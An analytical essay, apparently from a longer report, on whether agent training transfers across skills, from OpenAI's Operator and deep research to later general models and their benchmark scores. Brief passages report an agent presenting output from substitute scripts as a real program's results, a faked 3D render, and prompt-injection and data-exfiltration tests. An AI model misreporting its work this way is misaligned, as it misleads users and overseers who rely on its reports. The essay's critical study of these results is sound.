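OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, ten days before deep research. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as an agent with its own browser, in which it could type, click and scroll. The model behind it combined the vision of GPT-4o, an earlier general model, with reasoning learned through RL. It looked at a screenshot, reasoned about the next step, moved a virtual mouse or typed, and looked at a new screenshot. In principle, it could use any program displayed on a screen.

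In practice, it was unreliable. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model completed 38.1% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. It did better on websites, scoring 58.1% on WebArena, which imitates online shops, forums and similar sites, and 87% on WebVoyager, which has simpler tasks on live sites.

OpenAI also tried Operator ten times on each of a few everyday tasks. It added a shopping list to a to-do app every time, but found a Seattle townhouse that met a list of requirements only three times. It found a suitable London concert hall eight times when the prompt gave exact hours and told it to check the site's filters, but only three times without those hints. It succeeded four times with an online HTML editor. OpenAI's explanation was that the model struggled with interfaces it hadn't used much in training, and often resorted to trial and error.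 Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but this is unusually direct testimony from a developer that its model transferred poorly to unfamiliar software.

Operator was also poor at reading long articles and couldn't write a detailed report. Deep research could do both, but it couldn't set a filter on a shopping site or log in to anything. Access to paywalled sources was one of its users' most common requests. OpenAI also barred it from opening web addresses that it had composed itself, because an attacker might have tricked it into putting private data in one.

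Users soon wanted both agents at once. A member of the Operator team analysed users' prompts and found that many were research tasks, or requests to research a trip and then book it. Tobin had told Sequoia Capital in February that the two products were "pretty disconnected", but that an eventual agent should combine web search, computer use and the other things a human assistant does.

### Both sets of tools on one computer

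ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, had a text browser like deep research's and a visual browser like Operator's. It also had a terminal for running commands and code, an image generator, and connections to services such as Gmail and GitHub. All of these ran on one virtual computer and shared its files, so the agent could download a spreadsheet through the browser, change it in the terminal, and open the result in the browser.

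Sun told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI trained the agent with the same RL technique as o1. The team gave the model all the tools, set it hard tasks that required them, and rewarded it for finishing correctly and efficiently. They did not specify when to use each tool. For example, to find a restaurant and book a table, the model should learn to read reviews in the text browser, then switch to the visual browser to look at photographs of the food and check which times are free.

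The algorithm was familiar, but running it was harder than for deep research, which had trained with two mature tools. Each attempt by the new agent needed its own virtual machine connected to the internet. Sun spoke of hundreds of thousands of machines running at once, though Chu guessed thousands. Sun also said that training sometimes failed when websites went down or hit capacity limits in the middle of a task. These difficulties fit Tobin's description of AGI as an operational problem.

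The project was small for what it produced. Three or four researchers had worked on deep research for most of its development, and about six to eight on Operator's model. The two groups had worked together for only a few months. Fulford said RL needed very little data compared with pre-training, so the team could teach new capabilities with small, carefully chosen sets of tasks. If this holds for other kinds of work, reusing the recipe could be fairly quick, at least once the base model is good enough.

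Fulford said the team had trained the agent for tasks including long research reports, bookings and purchases, and slide decks, and had put a lot of effort into spreadsheets and data analysis. The team began with the uses it wanted to support and worked backwards to the training. ChatGPT agent's ability to make slides and spreadsheets is therefore evidence that the training recipe can be reused for new tasks, not that a research agent picks up office skills without being trained on them.

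The slides also show how much direct practice a new skill can need. The agent could research a subject and write a good report on it, but OpenAI warned in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that its slides could look rudimentary, especially when it had no existing document to work from. The company said it was already training a better version.

### The launch scores

ChatGPT agent shared few published tests with its predecessors. These are the ones with figures, in percent, with separate columns for Operator because OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o base with o3 before the merger:

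| Test | ChatGPT agent | Deep research | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 68.9 | 51.5 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.6 | 26.6 | – | – |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions planted in web pages | 95 | – | 82 | 89 |
| Resisting attempts to extract data from the conversation | 78 | – | 75 | 80 |
| Resisting attempts to make it fetch and reveal data | 67 | – | 58 | 75 |
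| Asking the user before a consequential action | 91.0 | – | 90.8 | 92.1 |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 89 | – | 92 | 98 |

OpenAI says that the new agent did better on WebArena than the o3 version of Operator, and significantly better than deep research on an internal test of financial modelling for investment banks. The launch post doesn't mention OSWorld, which would have shown whether the agent had become better at using desktop software.

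The new agent, which was trained on several kinds of task, beat the research specialist by 17.4 points on BrowseComp. This may be the joint-training gain that Sun described, but the new agent could also open pages that the specialist couldn't. Sun said the team had always wanted to give deep research a real browser because some content wouldn't load in its text browser. An agent that can read more of the web should find more obscure facts, even if practice at booking flights hasn't made it a better researcher. The new agent also had a newer model and probably more research training.

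The comparison with Operator has a similar problem. The Decoder reported that Operator's o3 version clearly outperformed its GPT-4o version on OSWorld and WebArena, before OpenAI added any research tools. Comparing ChatGPT agent with the original Operator would therefore include that improvement too.

The last five rows, from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), are the closest to a fair comparison with Operator, because ChatGPT agent and the later version of Operator both belonged to the o3 family. ChatGPT agent did better in one row and worse in four. The difference in asking for confirmation is only about a point, though, and OpenAI says the test understates the agent's rate. Sun's positive transfers evidently didn't extend to everything, but these tests measure caution more than skill, and the results depend heavily on how much safety training each model received.

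A new tool can improve an agent's performance without any change to the model. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing realistic spreadsheets, o3 scored 23.25% and ChatGPT agent scored 35.27%. When the same agent could edit the spreadsheet files directly, its score rose to 45.54%, still well below the human score of 71.33%. Direct editing therefore accounted for nearly half of its total improvement over o3.

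### Where the new agent did no better than o3

Comparing ChatGPT agent with o3 is more informative about transfer than comparing it with the earlier products. OpenAI describes the agent's model as in the same family as o3, so o3 is a rough stand-in for the base model, though OpenAI doesn't say the agent started from exactly the released version.

Software engineering wasn't among the tasks that Fulford listed, so it is a reasonable test of skill transfer. In OpenAI's tests, the agent did no better than o3 at fixing real software or reproducing changes that OpenAI's own engineers had made. It also did about as well as o3 in cybersecurity contests and at recreating published AI research, even though recreating research seems close to what a research agent with a terminal should be good at.

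Surge's agent, by contrast, improved at software engineering after being trained on office work. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 had already had a lot of RL on code and may have had little left to learn from other kinds of work. Similarly, the stronger of the two models Cheng and colleagues trained gained less on average.

On SimpleQA, a set of simple factual questions, the agent answered 91.4% correctly, while o3, which OpenAI gave a browser for this comparison, answered 95.4%. OpenAI attributes part of the gap to the answer key, saying that the agent's more thorough searches sometimes found errors in sources such as Wikipedia. That may well be right, but the agent also did worse than o3 on a second set of questions, about people, and OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation for those results.

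SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models on biology, found that the agent did about as well as o3 on tasks where finding and comparing several sources helps little, and better where it helps a lot. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which gives almost any other model an advantage. But it also chose fifteen hard virology questions in the same way, and the agent failed those just as o3 had.

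This is roughly what we would expect if transfer depends on shared sub-skills. Training on research helped the model in a specialised subject when the work there was also research, but it didn't make the model better at virology itself.

In SecureBio's test with unfamiliar software, the agent couldn't install or run a program for designing proteins, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures, so training on a virtual computer hadn't stopped this behavior.

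The comparison with o3 on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level mathematics problems, is less useful. ChatGPT agent scored 27.4% and beat both o3 and o4-mini by a wide margin, but it had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens per answer, while the other two had only Python and 100,000 tokens. The agent's training may have contributed to its higher score, but so may the extra tools and the higher token limit.

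### What the developers said about transfer

Sun made his remark about "lots of positive transfers" when Sequoia's interviewers asked whether the future was a single agent or a collection of specialists, such as a financial analyst and a party planner. He favoured one underlying model, even if a product sometimes gave it a specific role. Fulford preferred a single agent because it would be easier to use, like a very good chief of staff. Chu agreed because he thought a model should be free to choose any tool. He had seen the agent open the terminal to work out a budget during a shopping task.

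Only Sun's reason depends on transfer. His testimony deserves some weight, since he worked on the training and may have seen internal comparisons that OpenAI hasn't published. But he was promoting a new product, and he didn't say what he had compared.

The tasks also overlap. The agent has to research three competitors before it can make a slide deck about them, so training on slide decks includes practice at research. If its research then improves, some of the improvement comes from that practice and not from what it learned about slides.

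Fulford was optimistic about the recipe but less sweeping than Tobin had been. She described ChatGPT agent as the most basic version the two teams could make together and said the same methods could take it much further, but added that "we probably need other things too." She didn't specify what, though she later mentioned memory, personalisation and agents that start tasks without a request. Those resemble the on-the-job learning that Patel considers missing, and training on more kinds of task wouldn't obviously supply them.

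Chu said that the agent had become much more accurate than Operator at clicking and filling in forms, but that picking dates still needed work. Fulford said that this was, for some reason, "just the hardest task", and confirmed that she meant the drop-down calendar on a booking page.

This is odd, because OpenAI had trained the agent to make bookings, most of which involve a date. The agent had presumably met many date pickers in training, so the trouble probably wasn't a lack of practice. Date pickers vary a good deal between websites, and each new design may be like an unfamiliar interface, which Operator had also found difficult. The cause could also be simpler, such as small, crowded buttons. Either way, the training recipe had left a gap in a kind of task that the team had deliberately trained for.

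### Uses nobody had planned

Deep research had surprised its makers by catching on with programmers, and Fulford hoped ChatGPT agent would also attract new uses. OpenAI had kept the product and its name vague partly for that reason. Sun used the agent for programming. He liked that it made small edits instead of rewriting everything, and thought it made fewer mistakes in calling functions because it read the original documentation.

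OpenAI's own tests, however, had shown no improvement over o3 in software engineering. A programmer may still prefer an agent because it looks things up or makes tidy changes, even if it solves no more problems. Unplanned use therefore shows that people find an agent helpful for something, but it is a poor measure of whether training on other tasks improved its skill. Chu told Sequoia that people could ask the agent to do anything they could imagine, but that "it just might not do it well."

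Conversation may be a better candidate for transfer. Fulford said that deep research often handled several requests in a row badly, while the new agent was very good at continuing to work with users. When Sequoia's interviewers asked whether this had taken special training, Sun said the team had mostly focused on completing a whole task from a single prompt. But the model may have learned to hold a conversation earlier in its training, and the team gave no measurements.

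A larger example came later from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over 1 million of them for work other than software development. OpenAI offered this as evidence that the technology behind Codex also suits office work. It probably does, since an agent that can write code and handle files can do a lot with a spreadsheet. But by then OpenAI had also been training its models directly on office work.

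### From specialist agents to one general model

ChatGPT agent combined the research and computer-use tools in one product, but OpenAI still offered deep research separately for people who wanted longer, more detailed reports. Deep research ran on versions of o3 and o4-mini for about a year. OpenAI then moved it to GPT-5.2, a general model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release notes, dates the update to 10 February 2026.

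Computer use followed in March 2026 with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI called its first general-purpose model with native computer use. GPT-5.4 also took over the programming abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised for code. OpenAI's results for the three models, in percent:

| Test | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.3-Codex (code) | GPT-5.4 (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 65.8 | 77.3 | 82.7 |
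| OSWorld-Verified (desktop software) | 47.3 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| GDPval (work products from 44 occupations) | 70.9 | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| Spreadsheet models for investment banking | 68.4 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changing real software) | 55.6 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 62.2 | 77.3 | 75.1 |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.9 points higher than the coding specialist on one programming test and 2.2 points lower on the other. Combining skills seems to have done little harm, as in Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's models. The comparison can't show that training the skills together improved performance, because GPT-5.4 was also a newer model and may have had more training of every kind.

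The middle column is more surprising, because GPT-5.3-Codex, a model sold for coding, beat the general model, GPT-5.2, by 11.5 points at web research and by 26.7 at operating desktop software. This would be strong evidence of transfer if OpenAI had trained it only on code, but OpenAI may have trained it on other tasks too. Its score on OSWorld-Verified, the desktop test, also rose from 64.7% to 74.0% when OpenAI gave it screenshots at their original resolution, so more than a third of its lead there came from the higher resolution. The BrowseComp scores aren't strictly comparable either, since OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2, with a changed search system and a longer list of blocked websites.

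The general model also outscored an earlier specialised product, so a separate agent for websites no longer had an obvious advantage. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests tasks on websites, GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% using only screenshots, while the agent mode in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, had scored 70.9%.

OpenAI says it focused particularly on spreadsheets, presentations and documents when it made GPT-5.4, so it didn't rely on general ability to produce these office skills. Human raters preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's in 68% of comparisons. OpenAI's focus on office tasks continues the work on slides and spreadsheets that began with ChatGPT agent, and fits recipe reuse better than a sudden spread of skill from research to everything else.

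Companies have reached combined models by different routes. Anthropic offered computer use through a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI used as a comparison when it launched Operator in January 2025. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and ByteDance trained specialist models and then combined them. A combined model is convenient whether or not training on one skill improves the others, because the company maintains only one model and users don't have to choose among several.

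In July 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses technology from Codex. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says the agent gathers information from a user's apps and files, makes documents, spreadsheets, slides and web apps, and can work on a project for hours. OpenAI put Work, Codex and ordinary chat into a single desktop app as separate modes. According to its release notes for organisations, OpenAI began offering its GPT-6.1 Terra model in both Work and Codex in late October or soon afterwards, for tasks that include computer use and writing.

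ChatGPT agent is no longer available. On the help page *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI directs people to Work for long tasks and to a cloud browser for some work on websites. One user complained early on, in the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, that Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't hand over the browser for a login, as agent mode had done. The model behind Work was almost certainly more capable than the one behind ChatGPT agent in July 2025, so a missing product feature needn't mean that the model has lost a skill.

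## Scores on research, computer use and office work compared

OpenAI and other developers now offer general models in place of specialist agents, so anyone can test the same model on web research, desktop software and office work. If research skill carries over widely, the best models at research should also be among the best at the other tasks, and they usually are. But the leading models answer about 90% of the questions in a standard test of hard web searches and finish only about a fifth of the freelance projects in another test. Models can also rank similarly across tests even if no skill carries over.

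### Finding facts and operating software

BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science, politics and entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers made the answers hard to find but short and easy to check. They also confirmed that an early version of deep research couldn't answer the questions. The format is much like that of Sun's question about the conference paper, so BrowseComp probably measures something close to what research agents practise. It doesn't measure whether an agent can tell which facts matter to a client, or write them up well.

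The top scores leave little room for improvement. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 flagship, reports scores between 87.4% and 91.5% for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The original version of OSWorld, which tests how well agents use desktop software, has 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual machine, with particular files and programs open. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that the agent receives an instruction and works with the mouse and keyboard, and then a script checks the machine's final state. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test.

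That score makes desktop work look nearly solved, but a typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes and rarely involves more than one or two programs. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Yuan and colleagues describe a much harder successor with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, then gathers receipts from an email account, charges from a bank's website and personal details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. (Another language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.)

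About 43% of the tasks require combining several sources in this way, which a research agent ought to be good at. But the best set-up, Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning level, completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Clicking and coding were seldom the problem. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Xi and colleagues' much smaller agents had a similar weakness.

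A model can score well on a desktop test without much skill at using a graphical interface. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work on OSWorld 2.0 through code, file operations and programming interfaces. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its work about equally between those methods and the graphical interface. A model trained heavily on programming can therefore do well at some desktop tasks by avoiding the graphical interface. This is useful to the user, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned to operate unfamiliar software.

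### Full completion and partial credit

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score is not directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, because the two figures measure different things.

Yuan and colleagues divide each task into an average of 27 checkpoints, such as whether the claim has the right amount or the right receipt attached. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes an agent tested on the same tasks, defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks with a perfect score and partial accuracy as the average score over all tasks, including unfinished ones. The 20.6% is binary accuracy and the 72.6% is partial accuracy. Opus 4.8's partial accuracy was 54.8%, so the comparable gap is about 18 points. This comparison is still loose because OpenAI used a later release of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access.

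OpenAI's table gives only a partial score for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6%, so the share of tasks it completed is uncertain. Opus 4.8 got 20.6 of its 54.8 points from completed tasks. The other 34.2 points came from the 79.4% of tasks it didn't complete, so it averaged 43% on those. If Astra also averaged 43% on its unfinished tasks, it completed about 52% of all tasks. If it averaged 65% on them, it completed only about 22%, barely more than Opus 4.8.

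Another test gives a rough idea of which is more likely. Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks in 55 fields, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists both partial scores and pass rates. GPT-6 Astra has a partial score of 73.1% and passes 42.6% of the tasks. The gap may be different on OSWorld 2.0, but the pass rate there is probably also well below the partial score.

Revisions to the test also make scores harder to compare. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reproduces a table that Anthropic published in November 2026, with partial scores on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 89.3%. GPT-6 Astra has 79.5%, which is 6.9 points more than OpenAI had reported for it on version 2.0. The new version of the test, or a different set-up for running it, raised Astra's score by as much as Astra had improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in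 OpenAI's own table.

### Office documents and freelance projects

GDPval covers work that professionals produce as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. OpenAI built it from tasks in 44 occupations, with help from professionals who averaged 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quotation from a client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, following standards that the agent is expected to find on the web. An expert compares the agent's work with a professional's and picks the better one or declares a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the agent wins or ties.

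GDPval partly tests research skills. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that over half of GDPval's tasks rely on finding information. An agent trained on web research could therefore do fairly well without learning much about office work in general. About 5% of the tasks also assume a date that has since passed, so an agent asked to forecast the energy market for early 2025, for instance, can now look up what happened.

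*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks that come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks take place in 33 simulated workplaces whose files include duplicates, half-finished work and material about other clients. About 90% of the tasks require a written answer, and the rest require a file. A language model checks each result against a list of criteria. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which uses APEX-Agents to compare ways of giving agents tools.

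In February 2026, the best model scored 74% on GDPval but only 30% on APEX-Agents. Grading probably explains a good deal of the difference. On GDPval, a report can beat a professional's even if it contains an error, whereas an agent fails an APEX-Agents task if it misses a single criterion. Agents on APEX-Agents also have to work out which files are relevant, while GDPval supplies only the files they need. The length of the work doesn't explain the difference, because GDPval tasks take professionals an average of seven hours and APEX-Agents tasks about two. The APEX-Agents tasks were made harder with the help of language models, so they may be less typical of a lawyer's or banker's day than they look.

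The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the closest of these tests to paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork, including animations, architectural plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

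The first agents failed mostly because their work looked amateurish or was incomplete. Newer agents do much better, but they can still fail in ways that are hard to notice. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a realistic picture of its 3D model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that the 3D model was crude and untextured, and that the attractive picture came from an image generator.

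The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. Its overall verdicts matched people's on earlier models, but it gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from people, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models well, but RL against this judge would reward a lot of work that clients would reject.

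### The latest scores

These are recent high scores on each test, with the agent's *harness*, the program that gives a model its tools and runs it:

| Test and measure | Score | Model and date | Harness | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, correct answers | 91.5% | GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | OpenAI's own, highest score at any reasoning effort | OpenAI |
| OSWorld-Verified, tasks completed | 83.5% | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Not stated | Quoted by Yuan and colleagues |
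| OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed | 20.6% | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Claude's computer-use tool, several actions per step, 500 steps | Yuan and colleagues |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 54.8% | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | The same | Yuan and colleagues |
| OSWorld 2.0 offline tasks, partial credit | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | OpenAI's own | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.1 offline tasks, partial credit | 89.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, Nov 2026 | Not stated | Anthropic, via Journal du Net |
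| GDPval, wins and ties | 83.0% | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | OpenAI's own | OpenAI |
| APEX-Agents, tasks passed | 30% | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | A simple loop with 79 tools | Mercor, via Brand and Burnham |
| RLI, projects acceptable to a client | 21.25% | Claude Opus 5.5, Oct 2026 | The strongest public harness for each model family | Scale Labs |

The scores for GDPval and APEX-Agents are older than the others, and current models would probably do better. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported that the model scored 6.2 points higher than the previous Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

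Small leads in the table mean very little. Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the RLI, 21.25% to 20.83%, is one project out of 240. Harnesses also differ enough to affect the results. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents understates what models can do, because many of its 79 tools just wrap Python libraries that the models can already use directly. In its first RLI runs, the Center for AI Safety gave agents one hour per project. It now allows up to 24 hours, provides over 30 professional programs, and has a second agent criticise the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. Some of the rise in RLI scores must come from these changes.

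An agent can score well on research and still fail at most complete projects. In one early result, ChatGPT agent, which led OpenAI's own comparison on BrowseComp at its launch, had an automation rate of only 1.25% on the RLI, or three projects. The harness of the time probably held it back, but a better one is unlikely to have closed most of the gap, because many RLI projects require a finished video or 3D model, and knowing how to look things up doesn't help much with those.

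### Do the same models lead on every test?

OpenAI's September table makes it possible to compare four models from the same few months. Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench, a test of automating business processes, stand in here for office work:

| Model | BrowseComp | OSWorld 2.0 (offline, partial) | Agents' Last Exam | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | 72.6 | 59.3 | 41.4 |
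| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | 70.2 | 55.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | – | 48.7 | 17.4 |

The models rank in the same order in every column. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are only 1.1 points apart on BrowseComp, which tests web research, while Astra's score on AutomationBench is more than double Sol's. BrowseComp's ceiling may hide a larger difference in research skill. Even so, a buyer could not have told from the BrowseComp scores alone that Astra was so much better at business processes.

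The order above reverses on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Fable 5 scored 63.8%, Opus 5 63.6% and Astra 57.2%. Four models chosen by one company are also far too few to establish a pattern.

Epoch AI has measured the pattern more systematically. It ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.73. At that correlation, if scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second about 77% of the time.

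Agreement was only a little stronger between benchmarks of the same kind. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, which means that benchmarks agreed about 80% and 75% of the time. (A note on the same page swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) The comparison doesn't directly show whether research agents will become general-purpose, because Epoch's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for research, computer use or office work.

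Benchmarks that cover many years of models will also correlate highly with each other because almost any test ranks a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Epoch AI points out that its benchmarks covering only recent models might disagree more. Someone choosing between this autumn's models should therefore expect a correlation below 0.73.

### What one factor explains and what it leaves over

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that general intelligence in this sense describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. He applies the same kind of analysis to 39 language models and 14 benchmarks.

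Epoch AI's Capabilities Index similarly combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which Epoch AI wrote after the release of Gemini 3, applies principal component analysis to the underlying scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variation. All its listed weights were positive and of similar size, so a model with a high value tended to score higher across the benchmarks.

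Half is a large share for one number to explain, but specific skills and noise account for the rest. The figure may also be too high. Most models have no score on many of the benchmarks, and Epoch filled the gaps using the scores of the five most similar models, which tends to make each model's results look more consistent than they might be.

OSWorld and two other tests of computer-using agents, The Agent Company and OSUniverse, appear in the second component. OSWorld isn't among the twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of the first component's weight. Models with a high value on the second component were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, which is why the post calls the component "Claudiness". Computer use was thus one of the areas where general capability didn't fully explain the scores, although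 the second component was only borderline significant.

The post offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. For research agents, a deep world would mean strong skill transfer, while a contingent one would mean only recipe reuse.

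Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without its models also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The pattern has since weakened. In OpenAI's September table, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest FrontierMath problems, by 87.8% to 83.0%, and an OpenAI model led on OSWorld 2.0. Each company may have worked on its weak areas, or better base models may have improved everything, and both explanations fit the scores.

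### Why correlation doesn't prove transfer

Scores on research and office work can rise together even if no skill transfers between them. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of the quality of its base model and its practice at that kind of task. Practice at one kind of task then adds nothing to the score on the other, but a better base model raises both scores.

| Model | Base model | Research practice | Office practice | Research score | Office score |
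|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +5 | +2 | 25 | 22 |
| B | 35 | +8 | +12 | 43 | 47 |
| C | 50 | +15 | +10 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 60 | +20 | +22 | 80 | 82 |

The models rank in the same order on both scores, and the Pearson correlation between the scores is 0.99. But if training model D's base on research alone raises its research score from 60 to 80 and leaves its office score at 60, the gain on held-out office work is zero despite the high correlation across models.

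Both causes in this example also occur in practice. Later models usually have better base models, which raises all their scores. Developers also train for many kinds of work at once. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments" along with its advances in computer use. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained these two smaller models with similar methods and brought them Astra's advances in professional work, coding and computer use. When the next model's scores all rise together, nobody outside the company can tell how much each kind of training contributed.

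A low correlation doesn't disprove transfer either. Suppose two companies start with base models that score 50 on both research and office work, and each point gained from training on one kind of task adds half a point on the other. The first company's training adds 20 points directly to research and 5 to office work, so with transfer its model scores 72.5 on research and 65 on office work. The second company does the opposite, and its model scores 65 and 72.5. The model with the higher research score has the lower office score, even though half of every direct gain transferred.

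A comparison that holds the base model fixed, as in the controlled experiments, would help, as would a test that nobody has trained for. Epoch suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. If models ranked the same on a strange task they had never practised as they do elsewhere, separate practice couldn't explain the agreement. Better base models still could, so the result would support generality without showing that agent training had caused it. Epoch also concedes that outsiders don't know what counts as unusual for a model.

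### From benchmark scores to useful work

Companies are using agents, but so far with little visible effect on profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey carried out in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

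Of all respondents, 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as the year before. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its effect significant. But 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

These are people's own estimates, and the question about earnings covers all AI, including chatbots, not only agents. A company may also spend a lot on new tools before it earns anything from them. The survey ended before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show what the strongest current agents are worth. Still, flat profits are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents were already doing a large part of office work well.

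One reason why benchmark scores can run ahead of useful work is that someone has to check the results. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, an agent does it acceptably with probability *p*, and checking takes *c* hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, handing the task to the agent takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average, which saves:

time saved = *pT* − *c*

For an RLI project of median length, with Opus 5.5's success rate, *pT* is 0.2125 × 11.5, or about 2.4 hours, so the agent saves time only if checking takes less than that. For a two-hour APEX-Agents task with a 30% pass rate, the limit is 36 minutes. The real limit could be a little higher, because a failed attempt may contain work worth keeping, or lower, because the person may not spot every failure. In the bathroom project, spotting the failure would have required opening the 3D model as well as looking at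 the picture.

How task length affects an agent's success depends on the kind of work. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the RLI, where success was if anything slightly more common on longer projects. An agent can make a piece of digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it may fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Companies therefore can't use length alone to decide which tasks to give to agents.

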